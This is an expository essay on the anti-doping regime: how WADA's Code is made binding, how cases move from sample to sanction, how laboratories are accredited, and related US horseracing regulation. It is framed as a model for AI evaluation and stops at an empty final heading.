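# Shared Standards and Local Enforcement in Testing Regimes, from Anti-Doping to AI Evaluation

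## How a layered testing regime divides the work

In a layered testing regime, one body, the standard-setter, sets common rules and test methods. Separate local enforcers, such as a national agency, a sports federation or a state regulator, apply the rules and impose penalties on their own authority. The most developed case is anti-doping in sport, where the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is the standard-setter and the World Anti-Doping Code is the common rulebook. A new version of the Code takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governments working out how to test advanced AI systems face a similar choice about who should write the tests and who should act on the results.

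### Six functions

Any testing regime with penalties involves six functions, and what makes a regime layered is who holds each of them:

1. Writing the rules: fixing what people may not do, how a test must run and what penalties can follow.
2. Carrying out tests: choosing whom to test and when, collecting the evidence and analysing it.
3. Deciding whether someone broke a rule, which means weighing the test result against the defence and any other evidence.
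4. Imposing the penalty.
5. Hearing appeals.
6. Checking the enforcers: finding out whether the bodies that test, judge and punish do so as the rules require, and acting if they do not.

In a layered regime, one body writes the rules and several others decide cases and impose penalties, each with authority over some of the people tested. The two levels usually share the work of testing, with the standard-setter setting the method and the local enforcers choosing whom to test. A regime can be layered without appeals or checks on enforcers, but it would then have no way to correct a local body that misread or ignored the rules.

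A single regulator performs all six functions. For example, a ministry might write an emissions limit, send its own inspectors, fine a factory and hear the factory's appeal. Pure cases are rare because courts usually handle the appeals, but the term "single regulator" fits well enough whenever the same body writes the rules, tests for compliance, judges the results and punishes violations.

At the other extreme are voluntary standards, which nobody enforces. Anti-doping has some of these too. Under WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), the Code and the International Standards (technical rulebooks for testing, laboratories and case handling) are mandatory, but WADA's guidelines and templates are only recommendations. An organisation can write its own rules instead, as long as they meet the Code's requirements.

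Under mutual recognition, each authority keeps its own tests and agrees to accept everyone else's results, so no central body is needed. *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport* (Pavot, 2025) explains that the Council of Europe added a protocol of this kind to its 1989 anti-doping convention, so that a test in one member state is valid in another. A layered regime can also include mutual recognition, but the organisations recognising one another's decisions work from the same rules. Anti-doping is such a regime, and a ban from one organisation applies in every sport and every country.

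### From separate rulebooks to a common Code

Sports bodies started testing long before they agreed on what to test for or how to punish violations. Pavot, a law professor at the University of Sherbrooke, dates international concern about doping to the deaths of two cyclists in competition, Knut Enemark Jensen at the 1960 Rome Olympics and Tom Simpson in the 1967 Tour de France. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) began testing in 1967. International federations, which each run one sport worldwide, followed, but each adopted its own rules and so was close to a single regulator for its sport. Meanwhile, some states were running organised doping programmes as part of their Cold War rivalry.

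Under this patchwork, two athletes from the same country could take the same drug in much the same circumstances and receive different bans because one swam and the other rowed. In its commentary on the Code's penalties, WADA calls this "simply not right". It adds that many people saw loose rules on penalties as a chance for some sports organisations to go easy on dopers, and that differing penalties often caused conflict between federations and national agencies. WADA is not neutral on the value of common rules, but the same commentary also gives the opposing case. A standard ban takes up much more of an athlete's career in sports where careers are short, and some athletes make a living from their sport while others are true amateurs.

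Scandals did more than argument to change how sport handled doping. The Canadian sprinter Ben Johnson tested positive after winning the 100 metres at the 1988 Seoul Olympics, and ten years later the Festina affair, named after a cycling team, disrupted the Tour de France. Under pressure from governments, the press and the public, the IOC convened a world conference in Lausanne in 1999, which led to the creation of WADA. WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law with its main office in Montreal, and governments and the sports movement share its governance and funding equally.

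WADA adopted the first Code in 2003, and it came into force on 1 January 2004. WADA's monitoring of signatories, the organisations that accepted the Code, began with the Code, according to the account WADA staff supplied for the OECD's *World Anti-Doping Code compliance program*. Most governments cannot bind themselves to a private document, so governments committed themselves through a 2005 UNESCO treaty instead of becoming signatories. The treaty now has 192 states parties.

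The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), at the top of the regime, is older than the rest of it. The IOC created CAS in Lausanne in 1984 to settle sporting disputes quickly and, Pavot adds, discreetly. The Code later made it the final court for doping appeals, subject to narrow review by the Swiss Federal Tribunal.

### One urine sample, from order to sanction

Under the 2027 Code, several organisations may test a Danish cyclist who lives in Spain, at any time and in any place. Denmark's national anti-doping organisation (NADO) may do so because the rider is a national, and Spain's because the rider is a resident. The Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), cycling's international federation, may do so because the rider races under its rules. Once the rider has entered the Olympics, the IOC may too. These bodies coordinate their testing through a shared database. At an event venue, however,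 generally only one organisation may test. This is the event's ruling body if the event is international, and the host country's NADO if it is national.

If the UCI orders the test, it need not send its own staff. It has delegated its programme to the International Testing Agency (ITA), which was set up in 2018 to test on behalf of federations and the IOC and so avoid conflicts of interest. Under the Code, an organisation that delegates the work remains fully responsible for it.

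The collectors divide the urine into an A sample and a B sample and send both to a laboratory. Only a laboratory that WADA has accredited or approved can establish that a banned substance was present. About 30 laboratories worldwide are accredited, and the organisation responsible for the case, not WADA, chooses which laboratory to use. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, such as erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells, it reports an adverse analytical finding, which is evidence in the case but does not decide it.

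The finding goes back to the body that ordered the test, because the Code makes that body responsible for the case. If the Spanish agency had ordered the test, it would now be running the case under its own procedural rules, even with the same athlete, laboratory and drug. Whichever body is responsible first checks whether the rider has a medical exemption or took the substance by a permitted route, and whether the collectors or the laboratory departed from the standards. If it finds no innocent explanation or procedural fault, it notifies the rider, and at the same time WADA and the other organisations with a right to appeal.

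A real case had reached this point by 29 October 2026, when the ITA, acting for the UCI, announced that it had notified a French rider of an adverse analytical finding for EPO. The ITA called it an "apparent" violation, which is accurate at this stage.

For many substances, the responsible body must also provisionally suspend the athlete when it sends the notice. The athlete can ask for an analysis of the B sample, and if that does not confirm the first result, the suspension based on that result ends. Otherwise, the athlete can accept the charge and the penalty or contest them before a hearing panel. The organisation running the case must provide a panel that is impartial and operationally independent, meaning free from interference by those with a stake in the outcome. If the panel finds a rule violation, it also sets the ban according to the penalties in the Code.

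Sometimes two enforcers share one case. The organiser of the Olympics or a similar event may limit itself to deciding whether an athlete broke a rule at the event and, if so, stripping the athlete's results and medals from it. The international federation then decides on any ban.

Our cyclist, as an international-level athlete, can appeal only to CAS. A national-level athlete goes first to a national appeal body and may then go on to CAS. The federation, the NADO of the athlete's country and WADA can also appeal, as can the IOC where the Olympics are affected, but rivals who would move up a place cannot. CAS hears the matter afresh and owes no deference to the first panel. WADA's ordinary 21-day deadline starts only after everyone else's has run out, so WADA can wait to see whether anyone else objects to a lenient decision.

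If the athlete, WADA and the organisation running the case all agree, they can skip the first panel and go straight to a single hearing at CAS, the court at the top of the regime. CAS then makes the decision that a local panel would otherwise have made.

The remaining function, checking the enforcers, belongs to WADA. If the UCI had not ruled on the finding by a reasonable deadline, WADA could have appealed to CAS as though the UCI had cleared the rider. WADA is not a signatory of the Code because, it says, it monitors the signatories.

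### Who orders the tests

WADA writes rules, accredits laboratories, monitors signatories and appeals decisions it considers wrong. It says it "is not a Testing agency", but it keeps a power to conduct its own tests in exceptional circumstances, where the responsible organisation knows of a problem and has not dealt with it satisfactorily. Even then, WADA has to designate another organisation with authority over the athlete to run the case.

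Federations and NADOs order most of the samples and bring most of the cases. Laboratories analysed 256,770 samples in 2022, according to WADA's *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2024). Among the organisations that order tests, UK Anti-Doping, the British NADO, conducted 8,940 in 2024. The 2025 programme of World Aquatics, the federation for swimming and related sports, comprised 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes, according to the Aquatics Integrity Unit's *2025 Anti-Doping Testing Statistics* (2026).

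The ITA carried out the aquatics programme. It reports that its programmes yielded more than 44,400 samples in 2024, roughly a sixth of the 2022 world total (the years differ, so the comparison is loose). That scale can give a misleading impression of its role, because it ran the programmes for more than 75 federations and event organisers, which kept legal responsibility.

NADOs act both as testing authorities and as sample collectors for other authorities. In 2025 CHINADA, the Chinese agency, was the testing authority for China's National Games and also provided doping control at more than 130 international events. The agency that collects a sample therefore may not be the one that brings the case.

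### The argument for layering

The case for dividing the work this way runs roughly as follows:

- If every enforcer writes its own rules, some will write lenient ones, and dopers will benefit. Common rules close those havens.
- Local bodies hold the legal power to exclude an athlete, and much of the knowledge needed to catch one.
- A body that holds every function can bend one of them to serve another. Separating the functions makes abuse harder.
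- Therefore one body should write the rules and fix the methods, several others should test, judge and punish, and somebody outside should be able to review their decisions.

The history before 1999 supports the point about havens. But that point justifies only common rules, which a single world regulator would also have. The argument for leaving enforcement to local bodies therefore depends on the other premises.

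The premise about legal power is plainly true of sport today. Federations and their national members let athletes take part on condition that they accept anti-doping rules. NADOs draw their authority from their own countries. Pavot explains that common-law countries tend to leave the work to private non-profit organisations, while civil-law countries set up quasi-public authorities by law or decree. WADA, a foundation based in Montreal, could hardly replace either kind of organisation, because it would need the power to suspend athletes and enter training camps in nearly two hundred countries, and governments have not granted it that power. If they ever did, this part of the argument would be much weaker.

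The claim that national agencies and federations know things a central body doesn't is more of a judgement. A national agency probably knows its country's training camps and coaches, and a federation probably knows which drugs help in its sport. It is less clear how much of this a central body could learn for itself.

Separating the bodies is supposed to remove opportunities for abuse. A federation that does not control the list of banned substances cannot take the one its champion uses off the list, and a laboratory that does not choose the athletes cannot target somebody's rival. The Code similarly bars organisations from delegating any part of doping control to a national sports governing body, because of the potential conflict of interest. Such safeguards work only if the bodies really are separate. *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026), from iNADO, the association of national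 anti-doping agencies, treats independence primarily as freedom from control or guidance by others, which an organisation can lack even if it has its own name and office.

The main worry about layering is that local bodies may not want to punish their own athletes. The closeness that gives a federation or a NADO its knowledge also gives it reasons to overlook violations. A federation promotes a sport that its champions make popular, and a NADO may depend on a government that wants to win medals. If such a body is reluctant to bring charges, its athletes can escape punishment even when the written penalties are the same everywhere, and this is harder to see than a difference in the rules.

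Some of the enforcers have conceded the point. ASOIF (2016), the association of the summer Olympic federations, saw a need for a new model that would separate federations from decisions on testing, the handling of positive results and penalties. It wrote after the suspension of Russia's national agency and the allegations about the anti-doping laboratory at the 2014 Sochi Olympics, so it was considering NADOs and laboratories as well as federations. The 2027 Code requires NADOs to be operationally independent, but only encourages federations to keep their anti-doping work separate from the running of their sport, as far as their resources and structure allow.

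## What makes a shared standard binding

WADA has no legal power of its own over athletes, federations or governments. Its Code binds federations and national agencies because they accept it, and athletes because they agree to their sport's anti-doping rules, which are based on it. Governments have a looser commitment through the 2005 UNESCO convention.

### From a private text to an athlete's duties

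Olympic and Paralympic bodies, recognised federations and NADOs become signatories by signing a declaration. Under the 2027 Code, any other sports organisation has to apply to WADA, which can make it pay towards its own monitoring.

An organisation that signs the Code takes on duties itself, but its athletes are not bound until it writes the Code's provisions into its own rules and makes agreement to those rules a condition of taking part. Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility* therefore classes the Code as mainly soft law, enforced through private contracts. Amendments that place new duties on signatories normally take effect three months after WADA's board approves them, but those that place new duties on athletes have no force until the athletes' federation or agency changes its own rules, which it has a year to do.

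There is another step before the new Code applies to an Australian swimmer. Sport Integrity Australia's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards* states that each sport must formally adopt the 2027 version of a national anti-doping policy, and sets aside October to December 2026 for sports' boards to approve it.

An organisation that hasn't completed these steps when a new Code takes effect will struggle to hold its athletes to the new duties, and WADA can pursue it for non-compliance. On 3 December 2026, Euronews' *WADA prepares for new anti-doping code to take effect* (2026) reported that WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for a Code due to start four weeks later. The figure could cover anything from a missing law to a board paper awaiting signature.

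Governments commit themselves by signing the Copenhagen Declaration of 2003 and ratifying the UNESCO convention. Article 4 of the convention commits states to the Code's principles, but the Code itself is in an appendix that creates no binding obligations. The list of banned substances has a stronger status, as an annex that forms part of the treaty. Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026), three researchers at Swansea University, overstate the obligation when they write that states which ratify must abide by the Code and enforce it.

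WADA also takes the narrower view. In the Code's article on governments, it asks them to let testers into the places where athletes train, let samples cross borders and not interfere with NADOs. WADA's commentary calls these requests "simply 'expectations'". There is some leverage behind them, because organisers of major events can accept bids only from countries that have ratified the convention.

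### Harmonised but not uniform

WADA defines harmonisation as applying the same rules and criteria to the facts of each case. Two athletes who took the same drug can still receive different bans if one was more at fault, and the bodies that judge them can follow different procedures.

The World Anti-Doping Code separates rules that signatories must copy from rules they may adapt. Signatories must adopt the definition of doping, the list of violations, the rules of proof, the penalties and most of the rules on appeals "without substantive change", and can change little more than names and numbering. For other mandatory provisions, they must follow the substance but can choose the method.

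| Matter | The same everywhere | Local choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All international-level and national-level athletes | Where national level begins, and whether to test anyone below it |
| Violations and bans | The list of violations, the burden of proof and the penalties | Extra disciplinary rules for coaches |
| Suspension before a hearing | Required for the more serious substances | Optional for most other violations |
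| Running a case | Minimum standards for notice and a fair hearing | The procedure itself |
| Team sports | Minimum consequences for the team | Stricter consequences |

Signatories may not be harsher than the Code on individual bans, either. The British Olympic Association had a by-law that excluded anyone guilty of a serious doping offence from its Olympic teams for life. In 2012 CAS ruled that the by-law added a penalty the Code did not contain, and the association had to drop it. Many people in British sport supported the lifetime exclusion, but a penalty can't be common to all signatories if some of them can raise or lower it.

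Leaving definitions to local bodies can make a shared standard less binding. Recreational athletes can get lighter penalties, and each national anti-doping organization decides who counts as one. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* explains that the new Code narrows the category to stop agencies from putting high-level competitors in it. The new definition excludes anyone who has competed in a national or international event, or as a professional, in the same sport within the previous five years.

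### How the Code changes

WADA began the latest revision of the Code and the International Standards in September 2023, with nine drafting teams. It received 5,192 comments over three rounds of consultation, the last of which ended in May 2025. NADOs were the largest group of commenters in every round and made up more than half of the total in the first two. Only one athlete commission took part in the first round, three in the second and one in the third. WADA ran a separate survey for athletes, which drew more than 600 responses.

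The survey's influence is hard to judge. Most athletes who answered supported a proposal for shorter bans for athletes who had been reckless but had not doped on purpose. The final Code has no such category. It treats athletes who knew of a significant risk and plainly disregarded it as having acted intentionally, which can mean a full four-year ban.

WADA's Foundation Board makes the decision. It has 42 members: 20 from the Olympic Movement, 20 from the public authorities, and an independent president and vice-president (WADA, 2026). An amendment to the Code needs the support of two-thirds of the board, including a majority of the voting members on each side, so either governments or sport can block it. The board approved the new Code on 5 December 2025, at a conference in Busan, South Korea. WADA later made small technical corrections, which left the overall meaning unchanged according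 to World Bowls' *WADA publishes final versions of 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*.

Technical rules can change much faster. WADA's smaller Executive Committee can revise an International Standard after consultation, without reopening the Code. It can also issue a technical document, for instance to require laboratories to run an extra analysis before they report a certain substance. These documents take effect on publication unless they give a later date. This division seems sensible, because laboratories need to keep up with new drugs and athletes need to know in advance what counts as a violation and what the penalty is.

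The main changes in the 2027 text are these:

- An organisation that wants to drop a case after a positive test has passed the initial review must now notify the athlete and ask an independent expert whether "public policy or other compelling reasons" justify doing so. It can reject the expert's advice. But if an appeal then establishes a violation, it must pay the appealing side's costs and may face compliance proceedings. The change follows a review by the prosecutor Eric Cottier of the handling of positive tests among Chinese swimmers.
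- The lighter penalties for contamination used to cover only contaminated products. They now also cover other sources that an athlete could not have foreseen, such as physical contact with another person.
- The standard ban for the more serious substances is still four years. It falls to three if athletes cannot disprove intent but can show how the drug got into their body and that they took it for reasons unrelated to sport. It can fall to two even if they cannot show where the drug came from, provided that reliable scientific evidence rules out intentional use.
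- For recreational drugs taken out of competition and unrelated to sport, a first violation brings a flat two-month ban. Under the 2021 Code it was three months, or one for athletes who completed a treatment programme.
- Athletes who accept the charge and the penalty within 20 days get a quarter off most bans. Previously this kind of discount, of one year, was available only for bans of four years or more.
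- The right of national-level athletes to go on to CAS is new. The barrister Michael Beloff had advised WADA that if it could appeal there, athletes must be able to as well.

The old rules generally still apply to violations committed before 2027, although a panel can apply the new ones under the principle of the milder law. An athlete still serving a ban on 1 January 2027 can ask for a reduction in light of the new Code.

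### Private, public or both

WADA is a private body in law, but governments share control of it, and its rules can end a person's career. Walsh and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that scholars disagree about whether WADA is mainly private, mainly public or a hybrid. They found some agreement among lawyers that it is a hybrid with a strongly public character.

Walsh and colleagues argue that whether the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) owes a duty to the public interest should depend on what it does as well as how it is set up. They ask whether it acts on behalf of a community, exercises authority over people unilaterally, does work resembling that of a public body, and can be held to account by those affected. In their account, WADA makes rules, advises, monitors compliance, brings appeals and makes its own decisions. They conclude that it is public enough to owe that duty.

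*Autoridad práctica global* addresses the same puzzle through legal philosophy. The Spanish-language article tests the philosopher Kenneth Himma's recent theory of authority, which includes a thesis about sanctions, against WADA's case and finds that the theory does not fit this kind of global body well. The poor fit is understandable, since bodies other than WADA impose most suspensions of athletes.

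The duty would matter most where the Code lets WADA decide for itself. For example, WADA can take possession of stored samples. It can also agree to a reduced penalty with an athlete who admits a violation, and the Code leaves its consent to WADA's "sole discretion". Walsh and colleagues propose a test like the one many prosecutors apply when deciding whether to bring a case. WADA would have to state which interests it weighed and why one prevailed. They expect this would make its decisions more consistent.

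The proposal is open to a fair objection, because a prosecutor's public-interest test is partly a licence not to prosecute, and anti-doping depends on athletes believing that nobody gets special treatment. "The public" is also an awkward idea for a body that answers to nearly two hundred governments and the Olympic Movement. But WADA already has this discretion, and the proposal would only make it explain how the discretion is used. Outside review is light. According to WADA's guide, written before the Code's approval, CAS asks only whether a decision by WADA was arbitrary. The new Code already requires local enforcers to consider a similar question, since an organisation that wants to drop a positive test has to ask the independent expert about public policy and the effect on clean athletes.

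### A standard backed by statute

The US Congress took a different approach to horse racing, where each state's racing commission had set its own drug rules. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write national medication and safety rules for thoroughbred racing, investigate violations and impose fines and suspensions. The Federal Trade Commission, a government agency, approves the rules and reviews the penalties. Federal law requires trainers and jockeys to register with the Authority.

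Federal law makes the standard harder to refuse, but also opens it to a constitutional objection that WADA's contracts do not face in the same form. Congress generally may not give private parties coercive power and leave them unsupervised. An essay on AI regulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that courts have let private bodies help regulate when public officials supervise them and keep the final say. That supervision has to be closer when a private body has more power over people who never agreed to its rules.

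Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the FTC supervised the Authority closely enough. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the Act down because the FTC could check whether the Authority's rules fit the statute but could not overrule the Authority's policy choices. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules itself. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended Act in March 2023.

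When the Fifth Circuit reviewed the Act again in July 2024, it accepted that Congress had fixed the problem with rule-making. But it held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional because the Authority decided whom to investigate, search and punish, and the FTC became involved only afterwards. The Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth that September and declined to block the Act while a challenge went ahead.

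The courts disagree about whether review after the event amounts to control. The Sixth Circuit found it sufficient that the FTC could reverse a penalty and write rules restraining how the Authority enforces. The Fifth Circuit worried that an investigation or a charge does damage that a later reversal cannot repair. The DC Circuit had a similar concern about FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US securities brokers. According to the Cato Institute, the court found in a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the government's securities regulator had reviewed the merits. Plans for a private body that could keep AI systems off the market raise the same problem.

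In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuit judgments and told both courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which had allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because a federal agency kept control. The order did not settle whether a private body may enforce the law if the government reviews its actions only afterward. It also did not cover the Sixth Circuit's ruling, which stayed in place.

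The worry about unwilling parties also applies to contracts, though less strongly. A cyclist must agree to the Code or give up the sport. This is Walsh and colleagues' best argument, because it makes WADA's power over athletes look much like a regulator's, even though no legislature granted it.

### Those who stay outside

Any signatory can leave the Code on six months' written notice. For an Olympic federation this right is largely theoretical, because the Olympic Charter makes the Code mandatory throughout the Olympic Movement. The Code's strength depends on the desire to take part in the activities its signatories control.

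The big American professional leagues need the Olympics much less, and they have not signed the Code. They negotiate their drug rules with the players' unions because US labour law requires collective bargaining over testing. The resulting rules differ considerably from the Code. A baseball player's first positive test for a steroid brings an 80-game suspension, about half a season, while the Code's standard ban is four years. The leagues' players do come under the Code when they want to compete in events it governs, as National Hockey League players do when they go to the Olympics.

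Even a statute can leave a way out, at a financial cost. The horseracing Act covers races with a substantial connection to interstate commerce, which includes betting from other states. In 2022 the Texas racing commission kept Texas racing outside the Authority's jurisdiction by stopping tracks from sending their race signal to bettors in other states. The tracks lost the income from those bets.

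The Enhanced Games of May 2026 were a more direct challenge because their organisers let athletes use drugs that the Code bans. Under the plan described by Stanford Law School, the event offered $250,000 for each win and possible bonuses of $1 million, with medical screening beforehand and monitoring during competition. It tried to operate outside the federations' contracts. WADA called it dangerous and irresponsible but had no authority to stop it.

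The federations could still decide whom to let back in. Sebastian Coe, the president of World Athletics, said in 2024 that any athlete from his sport who took part would face a long ban. World Aquatics went further in June 2025 with a by-law that shuts out people, including coaches, officials and doctors, who compete in, support or endorse such events. The organisers sued World Aquatics, USA Swimming and WADA under US competition law for $800 million, and a federal judge dismissed the complaint in November 2025.

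The 2027 Code gives the federations some help. An organisation cannot charge people with using a banned drug at a time when no anti-doping rules applied to them, but WADA's commentary now states that a sports body may refuse or revoke their membership for it. This differs only slightly from the British lifetime exclusion. The British by-law added to the punishment of athletes who had broken the Code, while the new commentary applies to people who were not covered by the Code when they took the drug.

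Exclusion deters athletes who hope to compete again but does little to deter those near the end of their careers. Ben Proud, who won an Olympic silver medal in swimming for Britain in 2024, signed up for the Enhanced Games at 30. He said it would take him 13 years of winning world titles to earn what he could make there in one event.

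## What a common test can establish

A ban from one organisation applies everywhere, so a laboratory report from Qatar has to mean the same as one from Spain. Even with identically worded rulebooks, the reports would differ in meaning if the laboratories looked for different drugs, or if one reported traces that the other ignored. WADA therefore standardises much more than the list of violations. Its *International Standard for Laboratories* (2025), which takes effect with the new Code, even defines a suitable volume of urine as at least 90 millilitres.

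### From the list to the laboratory

WADA must publish the Prohibited List at least once a year, and each new version normally takes effect three months later without any action by signatories. A substance can go on the list if it meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can harm the athlete's health, or its use violates the "spirit of sport". WADA also lists substances that can hide other drugs. It bans some substances at all times and others only in competition. Athletes cannot defend themselves by arguing that a listed drug is useless or harmless, because WADA's decision to list it is final. This is harsh on anyone with a good scientific argument, but if hearing panels could reopen the list, they would soon apply different versions of it.

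WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing* covers how collectors take, secure and transport a sample. The laboratory then keeps a chain of custody, a record of who held the sample and where it and every portion of it went. Without this record, nobody could be sure that a result belonged to the right athlete.

The laboratory then screens the A sample for anything suspicious and uses a more specific procedure to confirm what the substance is and, where it matters, how much there is. Only a confirmed result can become an adverse analytical finding. If the B sample confirms the result, or the athlete waives its analysis, the organisation has enough to prove that the substance was present.

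### How much is too much

For most banned substances, any amount counts, which makes it harder for laboratories to agree. WADA sets a concentration that every laboratory must be able to detect consistently, but expects laboratories to detect lower ones too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the required level is 10 units and an athlete's urine contains 3. A laboratory with very sensitive equipment will report the drug, while another will miss it, and both will have followed the standard.

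For some substances, WADA closes this gap with a minimum reporting level, an estimated concentration below which laboratories should not report a finding. The level also gives some protection to athletes who picked up a trace by accident. Athletes cannot challenge the level, or escape a finding by arguing that the true concentration may have been slightly below it.

Substances that the body makes itself, such as testosterone, need a different approach. A CAS panel once called "endogenous doping" a contradiction in terms, because doping rules deal with what athletes take, not what their bodies produce. Laboratories either measure whether the amount exceeds a threshold or show that the substance came from outside the body. They can show an outside source by measuring carbon isotopes, since synthetic testosterone usually contains slightly less of the heavier form of carbon. Where there is a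 threshold, the laboratory reports a finding only above a decision limit, which leaves a margin for measurement error.

Choosing a threshold is partly a policy decision. Viret, Saugy and Botrè (2023), in *Creating equality through differentiation in doping control*, argue that setting a cut-off for a natural substance involves a tacit choice about how many false positives to accept in return for fewer false negatives. They cite a public deliberation in which Swiss Supreme Court judges, hearing a horse-doping case, asked whether catching the guilty justified sacrificing a few innocents, and how many. A single cut-off can also treat people unequally, because someone with naturally low levels can take more of the substance before reaching the limit than someone with naturally high levels.

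A negative result means only that the laboratory found none of the substances it was asked to look for. Testing for more substances costs more, and WADA acknowledges that in some sports and countries it may reduce the number of samples that laboratories can analyse. Some samples are stored, and better methods may later detect what the first test missed.

### How often laboratories are wrong

Even a small error rate matters when laboratories analyse hundreds of thousands of samples. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test wrongly reports a drug in 0.1% of clean samples. Testing 100,000 samples from clean athletes would then give about 100 wrong findings:

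100,000 × 0.001 = 100

If there were also 1,000 samples from athletes who are doping, and the test detected the drug in 10% of them, there would be 100 correct findings. Half of all the findings would then be wrong, even though the test clears 99.9% of clean samples. With 5,000 samples from dopers, there would be 500 correct findings, and one finding in six would be wrong. The share of wrong findings therefore depends on how many athletes dope, which is hard to estimate.

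The B sample should remove many of these errors. If the two analyses went wrong independently, each 0.1% of the time, the 100 wrong findings would fall to about 0.1. But both can go wrong for the same reason. The same laboratory normally analyses both bottles by the same method, and a second bottle won't reveal contamination that happened before the collector divided the urine.

Much therefore depends on the laboratories, which need two accreditations. A national accreditor first checks them against ISO/IEC 17025, the general international standard for testing laboratories. For example, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) lists the types of test for which the Drug Control Centre at King's College London is accredited. WADA then accredits them for anti-doping work. Its *Accredited Laboratory* certificate for the Seibersdorf laboratory in Austria covers only 2026.

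To keep its accreditation, a laboratory has to do well on check samples as well as in its ordinary work. *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* (Meija and Barroso, 2023) describes the usual annual programme. Each laboratory receives 15 blind samples, which it knows are checks without knowing what they contain, five double-blind samples, which look like ordinary athletes' samples, and two or three educational samples. Double-blind samples test everyday work better because staff can't take special care over them. They are also harder to arrange, since WADA relies on anti-doping organisations to include them among their own samples.

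A laboratory that got one in ten samples wrong would still have about a 12% chance of analysing all 20 correctly (0.9²⁰). The 30 or so accredited laboratories together analyse roughly 600 blind and double-blind samples a year. With an error rate of 0.1%, they would average fewer than one mistake a year between them. The scheme can expose an incompetent laboratory, but it cannot show that false positives are as rare as one in a thousand. Confidence in a rate that low has to come from the chemistry and from the studies that validate each method.

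The scoring of measured quantities has also been lenient. Meija and Barroso report that in the first round of 2023, none of the 1,350 results was three or more standard deviations from the expected value. Chance alone should have produced about four if the scheme's assumed spread had matched the laboratories' real spread. Meija and Barroso took this as a sign that the old method was too conservative, and Meija, Possolo and colleagues (2024) published a replacement in *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA*.

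### When a laboratory fails

If a false positive has had consequences for an athlete, the laboratory must immediately stop the analyses affected and tell its customers. WADA also counts errors over any 12 months:

| Type of error | Check samples only | Check samples and routine work |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2 | 3 |
| False negatives | 3 | 4 |
| Both types combined | No separate limit | 4 |

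Errors count separately only if they have unrelated causes. Once a laboratory reaches one of these limits, WADA's expert group must recommend either a restriction, which stops particular kinds of analysis, or a suspension, which stops nearly all work for signatories. The limits are lower for false positives, which seems right given the harm a wrong accusation can do to an athlete.

A suspension also raises doubts about earlier results. After a false positive, the suspended laboratory must send another laboratory any other positive samples that the same fault may have affected. After a false negative, it must do the same with stored samples that it may have wrongly cleared. It pays for the transfers and can appeal the suspension to CAS.

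Africa's only accredited laboratory, in Bloemfontein, South Africa, went through each stage. WADA restricted its work in September 2023 because of problems that included its carbon isotope method. According to Francs Jeux (2024), WADA suspended the laboratory on 1 March 2024 and later extended the suspension by up to six months, to March 2025. The laboratory's university said it would continue its ISO-accredited work and send WADA samples elsewhere (Loader, 2024). In May 2025 WADA revoked the accreditation because the laboratory had failed to fix "multiple nonconformities" (Medicine Hat News, *Africa's only anti-doping lab has status revoked by WADA for testing flaws*, 2025).

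African samples could still go to laboratories in India, Qatar, Portugal, Spain and Turkey, but Newsday noted that samples are more likely to degrade on long journeys. That December, WADA accredited a laboratory in Shanghai, making China the fourth country with two accredited laboratories, according to China Daily's *Shanghai Anti-Doping Lab earns WADA accreditation* (2025). Strict accreditation makes results more reliable, but it can make testing harder where laboratories are scarce.

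### A finding is not yet a violation

Two runners' samples might contain the same amount of the same banned stimulant. One runner takes it for a medical condition under a therapeutic use exemption, which is official permission to use a banned drug. The other swallowed it in a supplement its manufacturer had contaminated. The laboratory reports an adverse analytical finding for both. The first runner has broken no rule if the finding is consistent with the exemption. The second has committed a violation, because athletes are responsible for whatever is in their bodies, whether or not they meant to take it. Lawyers call this strict liability. Lack of fault can reduce the second runner's penalty, but it does not undo the violation.

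Whether an exemption is valid can depend on which body assesses it. National-level athletes apply to their NADO and international-level athletes to their federation. A federation must recognise a NADO's exemption if it meets the common criteria. If the federation decides that it doesn't, the athlete or the NADO can ask WADA to review the case. Until WADA decides, the exemption is valid at a national championship but not at a world championship. An athlete could therefore give identical samples at the two events and have a valid exemption for only one.

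The shared laboratory standard also affects what each side has to prove. A hearing panel must presume that an accredited laboratory followed the standard and that WADA's approved methods are scientifically valid. To rebut the first presumption, an athlete must show that the laboratory probably departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the finding. The organisation bringing the case then has to prove that the departure did not cause it. Anyone who wants to challenge a method's scientific validity must first notify WADA, which can join the case.

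These presumptions save panels from arguing about the same chemistry in every case, and they help panels in different countries reach the same answer. They also favour the organisation. The laboratory may give expert evidence to the organisation, WADA or the panel, but WADA forbids it to testify directly for athletes or their lawyers. An athlete who can't afford an independent chemist will probably struggle to find any mistake the laboratory made.

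Not every violation requires a laboratory finding. Only one of the Code's 11 kinds of violation is having a banned substance in a sample. Others include refusing a test, tampering with a sample and trafficking. To prove that an athlete used a drug, organisations can rely on a confession, witnesses or documents, but not on a lie detector.

### Comparing athletes with themselves

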